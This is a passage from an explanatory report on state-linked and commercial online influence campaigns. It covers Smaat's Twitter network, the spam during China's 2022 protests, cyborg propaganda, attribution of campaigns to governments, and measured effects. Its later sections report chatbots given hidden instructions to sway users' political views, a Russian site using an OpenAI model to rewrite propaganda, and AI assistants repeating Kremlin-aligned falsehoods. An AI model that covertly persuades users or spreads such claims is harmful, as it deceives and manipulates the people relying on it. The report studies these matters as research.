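The same network attacked the governments of Qatar, Iran and Turkey. It posted thousands of tweets denying that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was involved in the killing of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist, at the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018. Some accounts claimed to belong to Qataris abused by their own government.

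Much of the network's output was commercial, and much of it was political. The accounts also posted many religious messages, along with sport and poetry. Much of this material was posted automatically, apparently to obscure the commercial and political posts. About 7% of the tweets came from apps that seemed designed to post religious messages. Smaat's accounts also joined "support groups", whose members follow and repost one another to gain visibility.

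DiResta, Grossman and colleagues (2019) write in *Analysis of Twitter Takedown of State-Backed Operation* that the mixture of content at first made it difficult for them to assess the accounts, even though they had 32 million tweets. An ordinary user who saw one account's prayers and weather reports would have had much less chance of assessing it.

The answers to the five questions differ between tweets from the same accounts. The coffee tweets faked popularity for a commercial brand, probably for a Saudi audience. The tweets by supposed Qataris were political and concerned another country, though they may also have been aimed at Saudi readers. Some of the network's activity clearly extended beyond the Gulf, since Bloomberg's *Twitter Suspends 90,000 Accounts Used to Spread Saudi Spam* reports that accounts also liked, reposted and answered tweets about Western politics.

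One account can work on several of a firm's campaigns, so an investigator needs to judge each campaign separately. However, a platform can't suspend an account for only one of its campaigns, and Twitter removed the whole network for manipulation and spam.

It is hard to establish even who paid for the accounts. Twitter said Smaat had created, bought or managed them on its clients' behalf, though not necessarily with their knowledge. A ministry may pay a firm to run its official page without knowing that the firm also uses fake accounts to promote it. Ahmed Almutairi, one of Smaat's founders, was wanted by the FBI over the recruitment of two Twitter employees to spy on the Saudi government's critics. His case is good evidence that the firm's leadership was close to the Saudi state, but it doesn't show which official, if any, ordered a particular tweet.

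Twitter published data on only 5,929 accounts, which it described both as the network's core and as a representative random sample. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, so the other 82,000 or so accounts may have posted a quite different mix of politics and advertising.

### The spam during China's protests

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Urumqi, in western China. Many people blamed Covid restrictions for obstructing escape and rescue, and protests spread to several cities. People who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of those cities found page after page of advertisements for escorts and gambling.

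Fung's *Twitter searches for China protests bombarded by spam and porn* reported that the spam looked to some researchers, at first glance, like a deliberate attempt by the Chinese government or its allies to hide the demonstrations. The office of US Representative Krishnamoorthi wrote to Twitter about a "misinformation campaign" and asked whether the company had any sign that it was state-led.

The suspicion was reasonable because researchers at DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, told NPR that the Chinese government had used irrelevant posts to bury unwelcome ones during protests in Hong Kong. NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* identified more than 3,500 accounts that had tweeted over 72 times a day and mentioned China's three largest cities. Their number peaked on 28 November. About half were created in 2022, and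 researchers had also seen long-dormant accounts become active.

#### A surge that shrank

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory argued in *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* that much of the surge was an illusion created by how researchers collect old tweets. Platforms take days to find and delete spam, so a search returns nearly all of yesterday's spam but only what is left of last week's.

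Suppose spammers post 10,000 tweets every day and the platform deletes 80% of them within three days. A search on Friday finds 10,000 spam tweets from Friday and 2,000 from Monday. Spam seems to have grown fivefold since Monday, although the spammers posted the same amount every day.

Thiel tested this by repeating searches for the names of 39 Chinese cities. In his first search, begun on 29 November, he found a peak of about 70,000 tweets on the 28th. When he searched the same period again on 8 December, that peak had fallen by almost half. He also searched the previous two weeks and found that city spam had been common before the fire. In another search, on 4 December, he again found a surge in the most recent days, larger than the November peaks, although the protests had largely died down.

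NPR reported that the number of very active accounts returned to its pre-protest level in December, which seems to conflict with that last result. But NPR counted accounts that met a posting threshold in searches for three cities, while Thiel counted all tweets that named any of 39 cities. The two measures could move differently, and the timing of deletions affects both.

The choice of targets also suggested that the government was not responsible. Thiel thought that a state trying to bury dissent would flood the protesters' own hashtags rather than the names of whole cities. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University told NPR that they would expect it to flood mentions of the places where protests were happening, and that known Chinese operations usually promote the government's views as well. Searches for cities outside China turned up similar escort advertisements. A Semafor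 reporter who contacted one advertiser was asked where in Beijing the potential client was. *Twitter's Chinese "sex bots" may just be sex bots* (Matsakis, 2022) suggests that the accounts may simply have been advertising escorts.

New and dormant accounts fit either explanation. Commercial spammers constantly replace suspended accounts, and Thiel considered neither sign evidence of state involvement.

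#### The same sellers

DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) concludes that the 2022 bots were probably posting real advertisements, which hid the protests by coincidence. In its newer sample, the gambling accounts never advertised sexual services and the sex accounts never advertised gambling, so one operator probably didn't control both. The links led to gambling sites that seemed to be in business. During the 2024 European football championship, spam overran searches for the Chinese word for "Europe", which makes sense if the spammers were looking for gamblers.

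DFRLab also found that state-backed operators may buy accounts from the same sellers as spammers. Bots that posted insults and death threats to Vicky Xu, a journalist who had led a report on forced labour in Xinjiang, seem to have accidentally revealed the website that sold the accounts. DFRLab thought the harassment was probably state-backed. If a government and a spammer use the same supplier, their accounts can have similar names and creation dates, so an investigator who relies on those features could confuse the two.

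The dispute returned in February 2026, when Nikita Bier, X's head of product, responded to users' complaints about search by saying that the Chinese government floods the platform with pornographic advertisements during unrest. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* calls this an allegation of "enormous consequence". It deserves to be taken seriously because X can see login records that outside researchers can't, but nobody can check it from a public remark.

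The published evidence on 2022 favours the commercial explanation, though government accounts could have been mixed in. Linvill suspected there was something in the data but said that "separating the wheat from the chaff is really hard".

The case also shows why the question about political aims should be about the sponsor's intent rather than the spam's effect. The spam made news of the protests harder to find whoever paid for it, so X had good reason to remove it without first deciding whether a government was responsible. But accusing China of censorship requires evidence about the sponsor.

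### Cyborg propaganda

Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many real people post messages that software has written for them. An organiser sends an instruction, such as "oppose the new tax bill", through an app. A language model turns it into thousands of different posts, each matched to a participant's background and writing style. The participants approve the posts and publish them from their own verified accounts. Software then monitors the reactions so that the organiser can adjust the next instruction.

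Unlike the owner of a cyborg account, the participants may post everything by hand, while the organiser automates the production and distribution of the messages. A simple grid compares the practice with older ones.

| | People write their own messages | Software writes or repeats the messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Real identities** | Grassroots action | Cyborg propaganda |
| **Fake identities** | Troll farm | Botnet |

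Parts of the system already exist. Act.IL, an app that organised volunteers to amplify political messages, operated until 2022. Greenfly, a commercial service, advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message". Kunst and colleagues also cite reporting that LogiVote, which writes individual comments for users to post, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

However, the complete system that Kunst and colleagues describe is a composite of several products, based partly on promotional material. Their other example, GoLaxy, fits poorly because its leaked papers chiefly describe AI personas, not real citizens posting under their own names.

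People disagree about whether the practice is deceptive. Everyone who posts has agreed to do so and may sincerely believe the message. Defenders can compare the practice to a trade union, in which people with little influence act together. A language model can help people who struggle to express their opinions, and thousands of simultaneous posts might protect dissidents whom a government could easily punish one by one.

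Kunst and colleagues accept this argument only if poorer groups can use the system on equal terms, participants can see who is behind the instructions, participants can substantially rewrite the posts, and the organiser is publicly accountable. They argue that commercial systems fail all four conditions. This claim may be too sweeping, since it relies heavily on how companies advertise their products, but an investigator can check each condition in a particular case.

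Platform rules could easily miss a hidden campaign run by real people through genuine accounts. Facebook's 2018 definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour could have covered such a campaign, because it included people who misled others about what they were doing. Meta's current definition would exclude it, because fake accounts must be central to the operation.

Suppose country A replaced its 600 bots with an app for 600 real engineers in country B, and paid for it through a local company. Each engineer would receive a different post about the dam and could publish it with two taps. The sponsor would still be a foreign government, hidden from readers and pursuing a political aim. It is less clear whether the popularity would be fake. If the engineers liked the dam, their support would be real, but readers would wrongly think 600 people had each decided on their own to post on the same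 afternoon.

The question about faked popularity therefore has to cover whether people are acting independently, as well as whether they are who they claim to be. Even so, the engineers would not have broken a rule against bots or false names, and punishing them would restrict the speech of B's own citizens. Kunst and colleagues would instead regulate the companies that run the apps, which here would mean making the local company disclose that country A was paying.

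## Linking a campaign to a government

Someone who blames country A for the dam accounts might mean that the accounts serve A's interests, that people run them from A's territory, or that A's government directs or pays for them. Each claim needs its own evidence, but accusers often establish one of the first two, which are easier, and then assert the third. The escort advertisements that hid news of China's protests in 2022 served Beijing's interests, but that doesn't prove Beijing paid for them.

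### Serving a state's interests

Asking who benefits from an account's posts does not reliably identify the government behind it, because residents of the targeted country may hold the same views and several governments may want the same outcome. A government can also run a "false flag" campaign, in which its accounts imitate another country's propaganda, as Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) warns.

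Almost any behaviour can look suspicious to someone searching for propaganda. Pilaud and McCulloh (2025), in *Cross-Subreddit Behavior as Open-Source Indicators of Coordinated Influence*, studied 63 people who posted in both a pro-Beijing and a more critical Reddit forum about China. They suggested that unusually cheerful posts might be promoting China's economy, that unusually negative ones might be spreading cynicism, and that an even tone might hide intent. They classed two-thirds of the users as unusually negative but did not connect any of the 63 to a government.

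Attribution errors affect real people. DFRLab once sent Twitter a list of accounts it suspected of working for Hindu nationalists in India. Twitter Files' *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists* quotes Americans on the list, one of whom had never left the United States. Twitter's safety chief checked some of the accounts and found that "virtually all appear to be real people".

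### Running accounts from a state's territory

An account's declared location may be false, as the balloon study showed. Odd grammar was once a useful clue to an operator's first language, but language models now correct such grammar.

Working hours are harder to disguise when people do the posting. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) examined 2.9 million English-language tweets that Twitter had attributed to the Internet Research Agency, and found that posting fell by 35% on Russian public holidays. It found no clear fall in three later batches of Russian tweets, which Twitter had not attributed specifically to the agency. A fall would have been harder to detect in those batches because they contained only about 770,000 tweets in total, but different people may also have written them. A day off on 9 May suggests only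 that the staff follow a Russian calendar, as a private company's employees also do. Campaigns that use software may show no fall at all, because software can post through holidays.

Platforms can see internet addresses, devices and login patterns. DiResta explains that a platform may become convinced from this evidence that a network operates from China without learning who runs it. Operators can also hide their location, as Meliorator's developers did.

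Login data occasionally provides stronger evidence of a government's involvement. In August 2019 Twitter disclosed that some accounts in a network attacking Hong Kong's protesters had connected from IP addresses in mainland China that the country's firewall did not block. Since China blocks Twitter for ordinary users, this suggested that the accounts had official permission. But NPR reported that Twitter never explained exactly how it had identified the network.

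### Direction and payment

Website records can connect a campaign to a known organisation. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by a NATO-affiliated centre and a Ukrainian government one, describes how the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, traced websites that carried RT and Sputnik after the EU banned both outlets in 2022. Researchers counted a site as RT's only if at least two technical signs matched, such as a shared internet address and Google Analytics number. Some sites used RT's own name servers, the machines that direct visitors to a website. Because Russia openly funds RT, this evidence linked the sites directly to the state.

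Smith and colleagues also examine the website of a foundation that Prigozhin set up. Its registration listed a "private person", it used a cheap Russian registrar and free security certificates renewed about every 90 days, and it shared an internet address with some 1,700 other sites. Smith and colleagues accept that none of these features proves state involvement but argue that the combination raises confidence. That increase should be small, because these features tend to occur together on cheap Russian websites. The foundation's known connection to Prigozhin is much better evidence.

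According to Smith and colleagues, payment records are the strongest evidence. They are also among the hardest to obtain, because banks and payment companies rarely release them without a legal order. Leaked documents can serve as evidence instead, but a leaker may select or forge them, and a sales pitch like GoLaxy's does not show that a contract was signed.

Prosecutors can compel companies to hand over emails and payment records, so court filings often contain details nobody else has. But an indictment is an accusation, and foreign defendants rarely appear in court to contest it. The US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the Internet Research Agency acted at the Kremlin's direction. In 2019 Dabney Friedrich, the judge in the criminal case, said that the indictment alleged only private conduct by private actors, apart from a mention of government contracts. Both could be right,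 because the committee could use secret intelligence and the prosecutors didn't need to prove a link to the government. In 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against two of the companies, partly to protect sensitive information, so no trial tested the evidence.

Intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages or recruited someone at a contractor involved in the campaign. The public usually sees their conclusion without the evidence and has to decide how far to trust the government that published it.

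### Stating confidence

Microsoft uses three levels of confidence, borrowed from American intelligence agencies. High confidence means the information is good enough for a solid judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but too weak or poorly corroborated to justify high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary.

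These confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence, whereas words like "probably" describe how likely a conclusion is. The British government assigns numbers to such words, with "highly likely" meaning 80–90%. Confidence levels are easy to confuse with these probabilities. For example, a table by Smith and colleagues places Microsoft's "high confidence" at 60–79 on a 100-point scale, below a "very high" level, although Microsoft's paper has only three levels and no numbers. A reader could take this to mean that a high-confidence conclusion has a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

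Confidence can also vary within one campaign. An investigator could be almost certain that A's government runs the embassy's account and much less certain that it runs the 600 accounts that repost it, so Smith and colleagues recommend reporting a range.

### The claim that states run campaigns together

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, analysed about 120 million tweets from 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations. They reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states, with case studies of Cuba and Venezuela and of Russia and Iran.

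However, they assumed that every repost, reply, mention or quote between different states' accounts was coordinated. The counts in their table add up to 36,139 such interactions, or about 0.03% of the tweets. Accounts that post millions of times about politics could easily interact that often without coordinating.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested the claim by comparing 26 campaigns from 16 countries with ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics at the same time. They checked whether one state's accounts reposted or replied to another's, and whether accounts from two states reposted the same tweets, used the same links, hashtags or wording, or reposted the same source within ten seconds.

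For reposts and replies, they calculated how suspicious each account's interest in another state's campaign was:

score = (S / T) × (S / P)

S is the number of times the account reposted the other state's posts, T is its total number of reposts, and P is the number of original posts by the other state's accounts. The calculation for replies is the same. An account that makes ten reposts, five of them from a campaign with 50 posts, scores 5/10 × 5/50 = 0.05. An account that makes 1,000 reposts, five of them from a campaign with 50,000 posts, scores 0.0000005.

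Pantè and colleagues then checked whether campaign accounts tended to score higher than ordinary ones. In 197 tests, they found no statistically significant difference for any pair of states. Accounts run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed closely connected to Qatar's, but the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. Twitter had said the Egyptian and Emirati operation targeted Qatar, so some of its accounts may have been arguing with Qatar's.

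Wang and colleagues counted real interactions, but the comparison did not support the conclusion that governments had planned them. The 2025 data included all four countries in the case studies but not Saudi Arabia, Serbia or Indonesia, so the test did not cover every pair. It could also miss a few cooperating accounts among thousands of others. Coordination between these states therefore remains possible but unproved.

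### When private conduct counts as the state's

International law treats the actions of a government's own agencies as the state's conduct. The usual test for private people and companies is Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Their conduct counts as the state's if they act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of", that state. Attributing conduct to a state does not establish that the conduct broke international law.

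The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It declined to treat the rebels' abuses as American conduct because the evidence did not show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. A war crimes tribunal later accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the court kept its own test in 2007.

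Smith and colleagues grade government involvement on a scale that cyber policy scholar Jason Healey designed for cyberattacks. Two of its grades are for states that try to stop attackers. The scale can be compared with the law, but it is not a legal test.

| Grade | What the government does | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the campaign and does nothing | Not the state's conduct |
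| Encouraged | Endorses or repeats the messages | Not the state's conduct |
| Shaped | Gives some informal support | Probably not the state's conduct |
| Coordinated | Helps to organise it and gives technical or tactical help | Depends on control of the operation |
| Ordered | Has a contractor run it on the government's behalf | The state's conduct under Article 8 |
| Rogue-conducted | Officials run it without approval | Usually the state's conduct if they use their official position |
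| Executed or integrated | Uses government staff and resources | The state's conduct, without needing Article 8 |

A confident attribution can still leave the state's exact role uncertain. Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that one Russian campaign about corruption in Ukraine was somewhere between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". That finding could justify a diplomatic protest, but it might well fail the Article 8 test.

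The test is harder to meet when a state uses a contractor. If a ministry in A orders a company to create 600 fake accounts posing as citizens of B, its instructions satisfy Article 8. But the contract may ask only for "better public awareness" of the dam and leave the methods to the company. The commission's commentary says that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully. The ministry could then say that the bots were the company's idea. That might be true, since firms like Smaat use the same accounts to promote governments and commercial products such as doughnuts.

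The contracts, invoices and messages that would show whether a government was behind a campaign are usually in the suspected state, where the targeted state's investigators cannot search. In a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed a victim state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state controlled the territory. But the court still required the inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt, which is hard to achieve with only matching posts and shared addresses.

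### Who can attribute now

From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and networks that platforms had removed. DiResta, who worked there, recalls that the observatory's evidence sometimes supported a platform's attribution and sometimes didn't. The observatory has since shut down, and platforms further restricted researchers' access to data in 2024 and 2025. X released no posts from the bot farm it announced in August 2026.

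The US government has also cut much of its own capacity to track foreign influence campaigns. The congressional authorization for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, ended in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor office in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In August, the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

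European teams are still investigating foreign campaigns. France's government agency Viginum has done so since 2021, mostly from public data. *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, from the Psychological Defence Research Institute, describes how researchers in the EU-funded ADAC.io project updated the framework that Smith and colleagues use. Microsoft also relies mainly on public data and occasionally on its own systems, while OpenAI can see how propagandists use its models. None of them can see X's login records, so the best evidence about a campaign on X often stays with the company. There is no standing international investigator, so a government that distrusts a company's findings has no neutral body to ask.

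### The dispute over censorship

Many American conservatives believe that the closed units helped to suppress their speech. The Federalist's *Government-Funded Censors Violated Congress’s Mandate To Target Only Foreign ‘Disinformation’* (2023) argued that the GEC funded organisations that targeted Americans, although Congress had restricted its money to countering foreign propaganda. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, says documents from its lawsuit show that the GEC worked with the US aid agency, the British foreign office and media companies to silence Americans. In Senate testimony, Siegel (2023) criticised a former GEC head for calling a 1974 privacy law an obstacle because he couldn't tell whether an online user was a Tunisian in America or an American in Tunisia.

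The last complaint has merit because investigators often don't know whether an account is foreign until they have examined it, and by then a government may have collected information about its own citizens.

In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, a State Department under secretary, published documents that she said proved the GEC had used a Stanford-led project, the Election Integrity Partnership, to censor Americans by proxy in 2020. DiResta (2026) disputed this in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*. She helped lead the partnership, so she is defending her own work, but the underlying records are public.

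The GEC sent the project 15 tips, and the project marked several as out of scope. The project's own analysts opened most of the 639 in-scope cases it handled. Thirteen of the GEC's tips named foreign state media or their proxies, and the project raised nine with platforms. None of the GEC's tips included a removal request. Platforms took no detectable action on 65% of all the links the project reported and removed 13%. Rogers also cited nearly half a million tweets, but that figure measured how widely one story had spread.

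The story concerned leaked video calls of American left-wing activists. The GEC analyst who passed it on wrote that possible links to Americans prevented further investigation, but that foreign media might amplify the story. Three days later the analyst reported that Sputnik had amplified it. This supports a narrow version of Rogers's complaint, that a foreign-facing office passed on domestic political material, but not the claim of mass censorship.

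The courts have not endorsed the larger claim either. A federal appeals court found "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship, and another judge dismissed a lawsuit against the partnership's organisers after years of evidence-gathering. The argument about grants is harder to settle. DFRLab says its GEC-funded work was exclusively international, while critics object to the government funding any group that also reports on Americans. The Trump administration settled a lawsuit over such funding that The Federalist had joined.

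Five days after Rogers published the files, a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate coordinated influence campaigns and map bot networks.

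## What the campaigns have been shown to change

After a month, country A's office might tell its ministry that the 600 accounts had published 40,000 posts about the dam. The ministry presumably wants to know whether anyone in country B now thinks better of country A, which the number of posts doesn't measure.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Accounts and posts | The 600 accounts post 40,000 times |
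| Reach | People who had a chance to see the posts | A nurse in B has one in her feed |
| Engagement | Likes, reposts and replies | A student in B reposts it |
| Belief | Changes in what people think | Voters in B trust A more than before |
| Action | Changes in what people or officials do | B's parliament orders a second dam |

The number of posts is a poor guide to whether a campaign changed what people believe or do, because operators decide how much to post. A high number of accounts can be a sign of failure, since a campaign whose accounts survive only a few days needs far more. Engagement is also unreliable, because bots can like one another's posts. To measure a campaign's effect on belief or action, researchers have to compare people who received the posts with similar people who didn't.

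### A survey panel from 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues made that comparison for the 2016 US presidential election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). They studied 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter accounts. The polling company YouGov surveyed these people three times between April and the end of October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected every post that the accounts they followed had sent in the eight months before election day, about 1.2 billion in all, and looked for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

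A small share of users received most of the Russian campaign's posts. About 63% of the panel had at least one Internet Research Agency post in their feeds, which implies some 32 million American users, but 1% of the panel accounted for 70% of the exposures. By the study's totals, these roughly 15 people had about 30,000 Russian posts each in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average panel member's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median member's feed contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly went to people who probably already supported Donald Trump.

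Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed more between April and October. The survey covered eight issues, such as a border wall with Mexico, as well as people's ideology and how far apart they thought the two candidates were. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and any of these measures or people's votes.

Eady and colleagues tested whether they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and could do so for 17 of 18 outcomes. If changes on an issue had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, that would rule out an effect of more than 4 points. However, they cite a field experiment in which targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by only about 0.01 standard deviations, so the Russian posts could have moved opinions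 as much as those advertisements did without the researchers being able to tell.

The estimate for votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. Hillary Clinton would have won if she had also carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.23, 0.72 and 0.77 points. The top of the interval is close to those margins, but the panel contained only Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. If 0.78% of Twitter users in every state had switched from Clinton to Trump and nobody else had changed, the margin would have moved by about a third of a point. That is more than Trump's lead in Michigan but less than half of his lead in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

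The study is good evidence, though not proof, that the Twitter campaign did not decide the election. Exposure to the posts was not randomized, and the researchers could see what was in people's feeds but not what they read. The study also leaves out Facebook and the hacked emails that Russia released, and it covers a campaign from before AI-written propaganda.

### What AI changed in a Russian campaign

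*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares a real campaign before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly, part of a Russian operation, was a website that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators used to copy articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September 2023 they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published the model's notes by accident, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

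The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the change, and it covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues describe topic diversity as "almost twice" the earlier level, but their measure rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55%. AI may not explain the whole increase, because other things may have changed at the site at the same time.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers substantially more likely to agree with the article's argument. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This fits the results of an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues,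 2024), whose method they largely copied.

AI let the operators publish more without making their articles less convincing. But the participants read an article because researchers asked them to in a survey, so the experiment cannot show how many Americans found DC Weekly or read one of its articles to the end.

### Chatbots in experiments and in ordinary use

Experiments with chatbots have found some of the largest effects. Researchers typically pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, then ask their opinions straight afterwards. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI this way, on topics including a $15 minimum wage, and found that Anthropic's tended to be the most persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people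 to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured behaviour, including petition signing, and found sizeable effects there too.

These experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation about basic income with a chatbot that openly argued against their views.

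In a separate test, the researchers paid people to talk about social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to praise it.

| Treatment | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| The same, for people who actually received the argument | 0.068 |
| Hidden persuasion in a conversation people were paid to have, about social media | 0.168 |
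| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

In a hypothetical vote on basic income, the open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

The gap arose partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Although the researchers had added economics news and suggested topics to bring it up, 40% of users never encountered the subject. But even people who received the argument moved only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. They had usually read a few sentences about basic income while asking about something else. The group whose chatbot had hidden instructions also rated it as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

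### From an experiment to a feed

The average effect of a campaign on a whole population is

share of people who receive the message × average change among those people.

Suppose that, in an experiment, reading a long article about the dam makes people in B 10 percentage points more likely to support closer ties with A. If 2% of B's adults read it, support across the country rises by 0.2 points, not the 10 that a government would expect if it saw only the experiment. If those adults only glance at a post that works a fifth as well, support rises by 0.04 points.

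*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that long conversations full of information persuade best, but doubted that many people would have them voluntarily. A bot's post is very unlike such a conversation, and readers may also distrust an unknown account or scroll past. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said in 2024 that AI does not solve propagandists' main problem of getting their material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public).

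A feed could sometimes persuade people more than these calculations suggest. Most of the Russian posts in the 2016 panel's feeds were reposts by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow, a share that reached 75–80% by election day, so the messenger may have been someone they trusted. Repetition may also help. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people believe a statement more readily after hearing it several times, and software can repeat a claim in thousands of different wordings. A fake account can also bring up the dam whenever its operators like, whereas Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for an opening in the conversation.

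AI agents could narrow the gap further by holding long conversations with strangers. So far, the public evidence covers the accounts these agents ran and the comments they posted, but not the opinions of the people who replied.

### Reach in 2026

Companies that exposed campaigns in 2026 mostly reported small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put the suspected Chinese posts about data centres and tariffs in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement. This finding is fairly credible because OpenAI had a reason to overstate the campaign's reach, since it needs data centres and some of the accounts attacked the company. OpenAI reported a larger audience for the operation behind the fake Burke Institute, whose Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

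A 2025 campaign did somewhat better. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, described fake profiles that posted AI-made material against Iran's government, partly timed to Israel's military strikes. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor. Few people engaged with the posts on their own, but some posts got tens of thousands of views after the operators placed them in large communities on X and possibly paid to promote them.

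None of these figures measures whether anyone changed their mind. Even OpenAI's high rating for the fake research centre in Latin America is based on press coverage and politicians' reactions, not on a survey of whether Peruvians or Bolivians thought worse of Ukraine. In October 2026, DiResta concluded that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether they influence public opinion. The evidence above supports that judgement, though a large effect on a whole electorate looks unlikely.

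### Effects that don't require persuasion

#### What people talk about

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University argue that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. Their *Paths to Influence* (2023) examined how coordinated campaigns make ideas more prominent. Their newest study, which they discussed in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026) for *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, measures this effect. It followed 11 invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 spread between 2023 and 2025. In one, his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York.

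Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could measure the story's share of posts about him by counting those that contained both words. On average, each story made up about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

The 8% is a large share and, unlike most reach figures, can be compared with a baseline. But it presumably includes posts debunking the Cartier story and posts by the campaign's own accounts. The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, which probably favours the successful ones.

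DiResta says in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, that fake likes and shares can also crowd out genuine discussion. A politician who mistakes them for public support might act on it even if their own views haven't changed. Linvill makes the same argument about policymakers, but the 8% figure does not show that any policymaker misjudged public opinion.

#### Officials, journalists and chatbots

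There is direct evidence that false stories reach officials. According to Wack and colleagues, tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated DC Weekly's story that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Those members of Congress, like the Bolivian officials who denied the forged water recording, spent time on a fabricated story. It is much harder to show that the yacht story changed the outcome of a vote on aid to Ukraine.

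Influence campaigns can now also reach people through chatbots. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. People who would ignore an anonymous post may trust the same claim from a chatbot.

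Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, about 70% of the 128 counted answers from each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The testers chose subjects because mainstream news hardly covers them, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably far lower.

#### Exiles

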